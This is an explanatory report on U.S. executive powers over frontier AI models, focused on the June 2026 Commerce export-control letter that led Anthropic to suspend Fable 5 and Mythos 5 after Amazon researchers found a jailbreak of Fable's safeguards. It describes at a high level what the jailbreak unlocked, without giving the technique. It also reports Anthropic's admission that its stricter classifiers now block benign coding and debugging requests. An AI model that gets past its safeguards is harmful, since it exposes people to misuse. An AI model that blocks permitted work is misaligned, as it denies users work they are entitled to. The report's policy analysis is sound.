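# How a U.S. government letter can make an AI developer withdraw a model or a feature, and what powers the executive branch has over frontier models

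## What officials can ask for, warn of and order

No U.S. federal law requires a company to get a license before it releases an AI model, even a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Yet on June 12, 2026, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick sent one letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. This was possible because officials hold powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, and because most leading models run on computers where their developers can cut off any user's access.

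Only ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had told his departments to design a voluntary arrangement through which developers could show models to the government before release. He did so in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and added that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This disclaimer does not stop officials from using powers they already have, and a later clause of the order preserves the agencies' existing legal authority. That includes their authority under export control law, which Lutnick cited in his letter.

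### Four kinds of communication

Two questions are more useful for judging the legal effect of an official's message to a company than its tone, which is a poor guide. The first is whether the message itself creates a new legal duty for the company, and the second is what happens if the company refuses.

A developer has no legal duty to grant a government request and faces no legal penalty for refusing. Later in June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its coming GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, by Hadas Gold of CNN, who relied on one unnamed source. OpenAI agreed, as a step towards a public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that the company did not want this arrangement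 in the long term. To a customer, this looks much like a permit system, but OpenAI could have released the model to everyone without breaking any rule that officials had named. It may still have expected consequences if it refused, since the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic earlier that month.

A warning letter is a more settled instrument, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends the plainest examples. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) describes the warning letter as "informal and advisory". FDA sends it to a firm that, in the agency's view, has already broken the law seriously enough to justify enforcement, and the letter gives the firm a chance to put things right voluntarily. (For lesser violations there is a milder form, the untitled letter, which FDA's *Advisory Action Letters* describes as an initial notice.)

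A drug maker's duty to keep its equipment clean comes from the statute and the rules under it, so it exists before any warning letter arrives. If a firm with contaminated equipment ignores a warning letter, FDA may pursue a seizure, an injunction, civil fines or a prosecution, but over the contamination, not the ignored letter. FDA may also do nothing. The manual gives the example of a violation that would merit seizure, except that the goods on hand are worth less than the agency's threshold. FDA may also act without sending a letter first, for instance when a violation is flagrant or could injure someone. Because a warning letter does not commit the agency to anything, FDA takes the position that nobody can sue over one.

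A warning letter has to cite a law that the recipient may have broken. No statute governs the release of AI models, so an official who wants to send a warning letter to a developer has to find a possible violation of a more general law, such as consumer protection law.

An official who issues a directive claims to impose a duty immediately. The official may not have that power, but the company has to treat disobedience as a possible offense from that moment. The June letter was a directive, although press reports have called it a warning. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg News story, uses "warned" in its headline and first sentence and "ordered" in its second. Lutnick wrote that "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model, and he threatened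 criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. If the letter was valid, Anthropic had a duty by the evening of June 12 that it had not had that morning. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking an existing rule, which is what an FDA warning letter does. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, noted that a U.S. official had confirmed an "export control directive", and the firm described it as the first known action of its kind.

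Lutnick did warn of penalties, so the reporters had some reason to use the word "warning". But most legal orders, such as subpoenas, come with a warning about disobedience, and that doesn't make the orders themselves warnings.

A threat creates no duty either. Unlike the sender of a warning letter, an official who makes a threat says he may use some power if the company does not cooperate, whether or not it has broken any law. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports an example from October 2026. Michael, the chief technology officer of the Defense Department, was asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he agreed that they were. He cited the events of June as proof that the government would act. He said that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after officials found a way around its protections, and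 that the company was under export controls within two hours. If he is right, the directive began as a request. But this is one official's account, given four months later, and Anthropic mentioned no such request in its public statement on the day of the directive.

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to do something that officials have not legally ordered. It can be a request, a threat or something in between, and the two tests do not give clear answers here. For example, a polite request from a government that has just punished a competitor as a warning to others creates no duty, but only the officials may know what would follow a refusal.

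### Where a developer can act

A company's options for responding depend first on where the model is. A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell hosted access. The model runs on computers operated by the developer or a cloud provider, and customers send in questions and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore end access by no longer answering customers' questions.

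Once a developer has posted a model's weights for download, it can't shut the model off, because copies sit on machines that it does not control and may not know about. Taking down the download page doesn't affect those copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it to remove the developer's protections. A letter like Lutnick's, sent to a company that had already published its weights, could at most stop that company from distributing them further. A recall that makes the model stop working for the people who have it is therefore possible only with hosted access.

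Export law has drawn the same distinction for rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older advice from the Commerce Department that such a service falls outside the export rules because the provider does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user. In November 2026, the department made a large exception to that advice for advanced chips. Whether hosted use of a model counts as an export is a separate and contested question.

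The developer of a hosted model can intervene at several points, and some interventions affect users far more than others. It can withhold the model before launch, which is also the only step that fully works for a model whose weights would be released. It can limit who gets the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. After launch it can tighten the safeguards, the measures that stop the model from helping with forbidden tasks. Developers train some safeguards into the model. Others are classifiers, separate programs that screen questions or answers and block some of them. A developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the model, so classifiers are often the quickest safeguard to change, though a stricter one also blocks more legitimate work. The developer can also switch off a single feature, such as image generation, and leave the rest of the product running or, as a last resort, withdraw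 the whole model.

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked it from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards, could therefore give users some of the capabilities Anthropic meant to withhold. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which draw out some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden capabilities. Anthropic said that its own staff, the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It understood the government's concern to be based on a narrow one.

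Anthropic also suspected that no developer can currently make a model immune to every jailbreak. Its strategy was to keep successful attacks either narrow or very expensive, watch for them, and retain customer data for 30 days to study them. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying that perfect protection is impossible, and the claim does not show that Fable's particular weaknesses were tolerable. But if the claim is true, a developer told to offer a model with no jailbreaks can comply only by not offering the model.

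Lutnick's order in June restricted access by foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, although the government's worry, as far as Anthropic could tell, was a gap in a safeguard. Anthropic concluded that it could be sure of complying only by withdrawing two models entirely, so Americans lost access to them too. Its other models stayed available.

### Who holds which power

The White House can ask, coordinate and instruct the departments, but an executive order binds agencies, not private companies. Officials finalized the White House's voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter. Ashley Gold of Semafor reported in *White House's AI task force gets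 to work* (2026) that the task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology, and that it began by commissioning a study of risks that includes "model control and accountability".

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian technology. It can require licenses by publishing a rule or by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a specified export now needs a license. BIS once had a published control on the weights of the most advanced models, but the government had said it would not enforce the rule containing it. BIS removed the control effective November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

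Commerce's other body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models with developers but cannot give them orders. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. By November 2026 the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press story in El Comercio. Its budget is $10 million a year.

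CNN's Gold found confusion among developers about which office was directing policy. The request to OpenAI came from the White House, and the directive to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department.

The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, can stop buying from a developer. It can also designate the company a supply-chain risk, which bars or limits the company's products in federal contracts, especially defense contracts. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to come under the voluntary review in Trump's June order.

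The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can demand information from a developer and sue it over unfair or deceptive conduct. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes, including willful violations of export controls. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and leader of the White House task force, has said the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement against any AI wrongdoing.

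No statute expressly lets any of these offices shut down a model because it is dangerous. Members of Congress have proposed to change that. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers, but says divided government leaves their scope and timing uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late November one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on oversight of these models, was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other.

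The bill closest to a recall power is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026 with a Republican colleague. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it, the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, where the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to keep the ability to stop these systems, and they would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security. Once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order the operator to slow a system down or shut it off. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

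## The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter that led to the shutdown of two models in under five hours, although he had no kill-switch statute to rely on. He eased the restriction with a second letter on June 26 and lifted it with a third on June 30. Reporters saw copies of all three letters, so the government's demands are fairly clear. Its reasons are harder to establish because most of the officials who explained them spoke anonymously, and their explanations differed.

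### Launch and shutdown

Anthropic first released a Mythos model in April 2026, to a select group of companies that could use it to fix security holes. The company feared that hackers would find the model just as useful, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). On June 9 it released a version to the general public. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release.

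Anthropic released two models that day, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers screen its requests for activities such as planning a cyberattack or writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software). When a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead, The Hacker News explains.

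The government knew about the launch in advance. Its testers had attacked Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, and an unnamed person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the model's deployment, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said officials had made it clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for Trump's new executive order.

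Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on June 11, according to press reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

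Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12, and a series of calls followed. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received Lutnick's letter.

Lutnick addressed the letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The license requirement covered both models and applied "to any destination worldwide" as well as to foreign persons anywhere, according to the text in The Straits Times. It explicitly included transfers within the United States and deemed exports. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which export law treats as an export to that person's country. Read literally, the requirement also covered American customers abroad, if using a hosted model counts as an export at all.

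The requirement took effect immediately and was to last "until further notice". Lutnick threatened penalties and explained how to apply for a license. The export rules he cited included one about technology that foreign military intelligence might use.

He did not formally ban anything. Anthropic could have applied for licenses and resumed serving foreign customers as it received the licenses. But by its own account it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and it had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user.

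Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recorded the shutdown of Fable and posted his log. He could still use the model at 9:01 p.m. Eastern time, so he ran a script that sent it a short greeting about once a minute. It answered as usual just before 9:58, but at 9:59 the script got an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8 instead. Willison lost access four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, though other users may have lost it a little earlier or later.

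### The talks and the two later letters

The Commerce Department sent the letter privately. A U.S. official confirmed that it came from Commerce, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the text on June 16, as Harvard Law Review notes. On June 18, House members of both parties wrote to the department to ask for the factual and technical basis of its action (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). A week after the order, the government had still given no official explanation, according to a news report that Liccardo's office also posted.

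Anthropic's staff met officials online every day, and some senior engineers traveled to Washington over the first weekend. On Monday, June 15, they met Commerce officials to negotiate a solution, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. By then, more than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Lutnick was in France with Trump for a summit, but he later joined the talks. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, was among the executives who dealt with him.

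Lutnick sent his second letter on June 26, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes a copy of the letter, in which he decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. More than 100 U.S. institutions regained access, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

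Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex to the letter, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Lutnick had narrowed the license requirement rather than granted a license. He reserved the right to widen the requirement again "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of organizations "at any time".

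He had also switched from sorting users by nationality, his June 12 criterion, to sorting them by employer. Anthropic could check a user's employer but not their nationality. A French engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5 again, but the second letter did not restore access for unlisted companies, even those with an all-American staff. Anthropic had understood the first letter to restrict only foreign nationals, but its own shutdown had cut off Americans too.

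The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed as they were, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This order makes some sense because officials could manage the risk of Mythos 5 by choosing who used it. Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account, so its safeguards were the main protection, and the government wanted them settled first.

On June 30, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). That evening, Anthropic said Commerce had lifted the controls on both models. No law had required anyone to approve Fable 5 when it launched three weeks earlier. In the third letter, which Ghaffary and Eastland's colleagues at Bloomberg saw, Lutnick said Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models" and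 had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1.

The affair lasted eighteen days. In an August letter to the department, senators noted that the two sides had negotiated the settlement "outside of public view" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

### Why the government acted

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X on June 13 about a warning from a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. Anthropic confirmed in its June 30 notice that the directive came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' report. The two sides agree on what prompted the directive but disagree about how serious the finding was and how Anthropic reacted to it.

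On the day of the letter, Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable identified a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them too, without any bypass. Its June 30 notice added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its own Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

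Administration officials described a much worse problem to Fox Business, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's account is more specific and on the record, but the company was assessing its own product. Its comparison suggests that other models could match what Fable did in Amazon's report, but it can't show what a determined attacker might have got out of Fable with the same technique.

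The most bitter dispute is over whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Sacks said on the record that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government reluctantly imposed the export control. An unnamed official gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, but said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another official complained to Fox Business of Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, and that the controls were a last resort. Emil Michael's account from October also supports the administration's side.

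Sources close to Anthropic, also unnamed, deny most of this. They told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. They said the officials gave no details on the first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

The dispute may be partly about wording. Politico reported, according to Nolan, that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. If officials had asked him to take the model down and he answered that so small a flaw did not justify it, they could call this a refusal, and Anthropic could still truthfully say that it had never refused to fix anything. But Sacks says that Amodei had the option of a fix and turned that down too, which directly contradicts Anthropic's account. Only the people on the calls can know who is right, and they all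 have a stake in the answer.

Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. By that evening, though, the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive, so it had a good idea of what the problem was even without a written explanation from the government.

Officials disagreed about what would end the restriction. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might happen within a few weeks. Anthropic had little influence over that work. Sacks, by contrast, wrote that the issue "should be easily resolved" and that resolving it was up to Anthropic. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited Anthropic's pledges as reasons in his letter, according to Bloomberg.

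In the letter of June 12, Lutnick gave a reason unrelated to Anthropic's behavior. Freifeld, who worked from a copy, reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg's reporters, who had also seen the letter, wrote that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right. An unacceptable risk of this kind is the legal test in the regulation Lutnick cited, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so he had to assert it to use the regulation. He could do that without giving any supporting facts, and the House members were asking for those facts on June 18.

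A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. This explanation has the weakest support of all, but two weeks later the Washington Examiner gave concern over Chinese access as the reason for the restrictions, without attribution.

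Some critics suspected a grudge, because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon in a dispute over military uses of its models. According to Nolan, Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, was unsure whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or just extreme hawkishness about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

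Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, the export control agency, did not testify about the letter until July. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand. When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing center, and that the government makes its own independent assessments of frontier models. He did not make clear what anyone in the government had concluded about Fable by the afternoon of June 12.

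Kessler's emphasis on dissemination does fit Lutnick's decision to restrict Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, which the jailbreak alone doesn't explain. The users of Mythos 5 didn't need a jailbreak, because Anthropic had given it to them with fewer safeguards so that they could do cybersecurity work. An official worried only about a gap in Fable's safeguards, and not about the spread of the underlying model, could have left Mythos 5 alone.

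For Fable 5, however, the jailbreak is the best-supported explanation. Both sides point to Amazon's finding, and according to Ghaffary and Eastland, reversing the controls depended mainly on easing White House concerns that bad actors could get around the guardrails.

### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to catch the behavior described in Amazon's report. It did not remove a feature from Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. As before, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

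How often legitimate users are blocked depends on how Anthropic sets its classifiers. Anthropic sorts requests into benign, ambiguous (such as a search for vulnerabilities, which could serve attack or defense) and plainly harmful. The classifiers are meant to block everything ambiguous or harmful. They also block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. A wide margin frustrates legitimate users, but it also means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic had made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and it believes that every jailbreak reported so far reached only the margin or, at worst, ambiguous requests.

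Anthropic had already meant to block the behavior in Amazon's report, so the new classifier did not prohibit a new kind of request. It blocks that behavior more reliably but raises more false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable now flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gives no figure. As a result, programmers fixing ordinary bugs will sometimes have their requests rerouted to a weaker model. Anthropic promises to refine the classifier.

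This was the closest the episode came to a disabled feature. Users lost all of Fable for more than two weeks, and when it returned, it was somewhat less reliable for one kind of work. No public document shows officials ordering that change, but Anthropic made it while the government was keeping the entire model off the market, so it is hard to call the change voluntary.

It is also unclear how much the change improved safety. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable and write the same demonstration. The new classifier therefore passes a blocked request to a model that can do the same task, unless other safeguards stop it there. If Anthropic's results are right, the classifier adds little protection against the behavior Amazon reported, but it did give the government a specific fix to examine.

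CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of the government testers' view, so it deserves some caution. The praise is also awkward for the government because it covers the old safeguards, and a gap in those was supposedly the reason for the restriction. CAISI may have tested them only after the letter went out, or the department may have thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model of this kind.

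Anthropic announced no new safeguards for Mythos 5, but after June 30 the model was available only to U.S. organizations that the government had approved, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners in the U.S. and abroad. Yet it had said that Commerce had lifted the export controls on both models. If so, the license requirement no longer explains why those partners had to wait. Anthropic seems to have kept to the government's list by agreement, so what began as a directive now worked more like a request. S&P Global called the outcome a partial reversal, which fairly describes what happened to Mythos 5 in practice.

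Anthropic also made promises about its future models. Lutnick had mentioned them only vaguely in his letters, and Anthropic set them out in the June 30 notice under four headings:

- Government partners will get earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic will assign technical staff to help them.
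- When someone finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will quickly investigate and notify the government. It will also share its new safeguards for independent testing, and let officials see its reports on malicious use before publication.
- Anthropic will set up teams to work on research priorities that it shares with the government, and supply computing power for government testing.
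- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a common but voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The law firm Steptoe treats promises of this kind as conditions of Fable's return. The conditions are loose, because Anthropic did not specify a length of time for the testing or an amount of computing power, and it did not promise to hold a model back if the government's testers objected. Anthropic also said that the list combined new proposals with existing work, including nearly two years of cooperation on testing before release, so Lutnick already had some of what Anthropic promised.

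Anthropic's remaining proposal was an industry-wide scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Developers had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is, and governments had no agreed point at which to act. Anthropic began drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, using four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things, though the officials who spoke to Fox Business would presumably have scored it high.

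## Export license requirements imposed by letter

Lutnick's June letter had a new kind of target, but the Commerce Department has for years used private letters to restrict particular companies' exports, mostly of chips and the machines that make them, without first publishing a rule. The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorizes the president to regulate exports of civilian goods, software and technology, mainly through Commerce. The department's export control bureau, BIS, regulates these exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

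An exporter normally works out for itself whether it needs a license. It looks up its product on the published Commerce Control List and checks the destination. It must also check Part 744 of the regulations, which restricts exports for dangerous uses or to dangerous users, even if the product is not on the list. Several sections of Part 744 also let BIS tell an exporter directly that it needs a license. A letter that does this is called an "is informed" letter.

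### How the procedure works

Section 744.22(b) is the paragraph that matters for Anthropic. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) introduced BIS's controls on foreign military intelligence, and the current text is in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Before telling a company that it needs a license, BIS must find "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, a 'military-intelligence end use'" in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few other countries such as Iran and North Korea. A similar risk involving a "military-intelligence end user" from one of these countries also suffices.

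An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. An "end use" is developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain weapons and other military items in support of such an organization. If a Chinese military spy used an AI model to break into a computer, that might not count as an end use, but the spy would belong to an end user.

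BIS can require a license by letter without showing that anyone has diverted anything or that the exporter suspects a customer. The section's general prohibition, by contrast, requires a license only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. The section does not specify how large a risk must be to count as unacceptable, or require BIS to share its evidence with the company.

According to S&P Global, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review license applications. Imposing a license requirement can therefore take fewer officials than approving a license.

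BIS can inform a company of a license requirement individually or through the Federal Register. An individual letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with an equally capable product can keep exporting without a license.

The duty begins as soon as BIS informs the company, and section 744.22 has no grace period. In an older text of Part 744, BIS even told exporters to halt shipments already in transit, though that text concerned similar paragraphs about other dangerous uses. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. That figure probably comes from the phone call before the letter, since the letter gave no such period.

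A company applying to BIS for a license must state on the form that section 744.22 is the reason and include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. This requirement suits a chip maker with one suspicious customer, but a company with millions of ordinary users would have little to report. BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial, meaning it will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Section 744.22 allows one license exception, for certain government transactions.

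A license requirement under this section is therefore much closer to a ban than it sounds. Anthropic's foreign users regained access to the models because Lutnick changed and then withdrew the requirement, not because BIS processed license applications.

By statute, a company that exports without a required license faces civil penalties of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the $300,000 to $374,474 per violation as of August 2026, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, a bill by Senators Kennedy and Kim, would raise the statutory $300,000 to $1.2 million. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, and it can also bar a company from exporting.

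To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to prove that a violation was willful, as the Justice Department explains in a court filing. The maximum criminal fine is $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. A letter makes willfulness easier to prove because its recipient can no longer claim ignorance of the requirement. PolicyRisk's *§4819 Penalties* summarizes the other forbidden acts, which include helping someone else break the rules and lying to investigators.

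For a hosted model, it is unclear whether violations would be counted by customer, session or answer. The maximum civil penalty for a thousand violations would be more than $374 million, and Fable 5 had far more than a thousand foreign users.

### Which provision Lutnick used

Before the text of the June letter was public, lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed to Commerce's power to inform companies that they need a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. This guess was reasonable because Commerce had used that power fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and people worry that AI models could help someone build a biological weapon.

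The reported text suggests that the letter relied on the military-intelligence provision instead. Mayer Brown identifies section 744.22(b) as one of two grounds in the letter, and the risk Lutnick cited, as reported by Freifeld, is the one that section requires. Four House members had the same understanding in their June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), but asked him to confirm it.

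The wording of the regulation and of the letter, as The Straits Times and Freifeld reported it, compares as follows:

| | Section 744.22(b) | Lutnick's letter of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)" | exports, reexports and in-country transfers, including deemed ones |
| Item | any item subject to the EAR | the Mythos and Fable models |
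| Risk | use by, or diversion to, military intelligence | the same |
| Countries that pose the risk | China, Russia and other listed countries | China, Russia and other countries of concern |
| Recipients who need a license | no limit stated | any destination, and any foreign person anywhere |

The letter closely matches the regulation on the risk, but the two are harder to reconcile on the recipients. The regulation covers "specific" exports, and it is a stretch to call every use of a mass-market product by every foreigner specific. A worldwide requirement is still not absurd in itself, since the countries in the regulation are where the danger lies, not necessarily where the goods go first. A chip shipped to Malaysia can end up in China, and a Chinese officer could open an account from Singapore. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the risk in the public record, given the models' reported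 hacking abilities, but says that a requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, has no precedent.

The section also covers only items that are "subject to the EAR", and it is contested whether a hosted model is one.

Lutnick's second ground was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The House members read the statute as requiring an interagency and public notice process before Commerce can identify such a technology, and they asked whether the department had followed it. Kessler later said that the action had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, and Lutnick had sent the letter privately. If the House members are right about the statute, Commerce skipped steps required for this ground. Section 744.22(b) does not require those steps, so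 it is the safer ground on procedure, though not on scope.

### Earlier letters to chip and software companies

Commerce does not publish "is informed" letters, so most of what the public knows about earlier ones comes from what the recipients told investors.

On August 26, 2022, the government informed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a license to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately and also covered future Nvidia chips of about the same power. Officials cited the risk of military use. Nvidia told investors that the requirement put about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales in doubt and might delay the H100. Within days, the government authorized the exports that Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, faced a similar requirement for its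 MI250 chip but did not expect a material loss.

In October 2022, BIS published a rule that restricted such chips for all exporters. Nvidia responded with the A800, a slower version for China that fell just outside the limits, and a year later BIS tightened the rule to cover that too.

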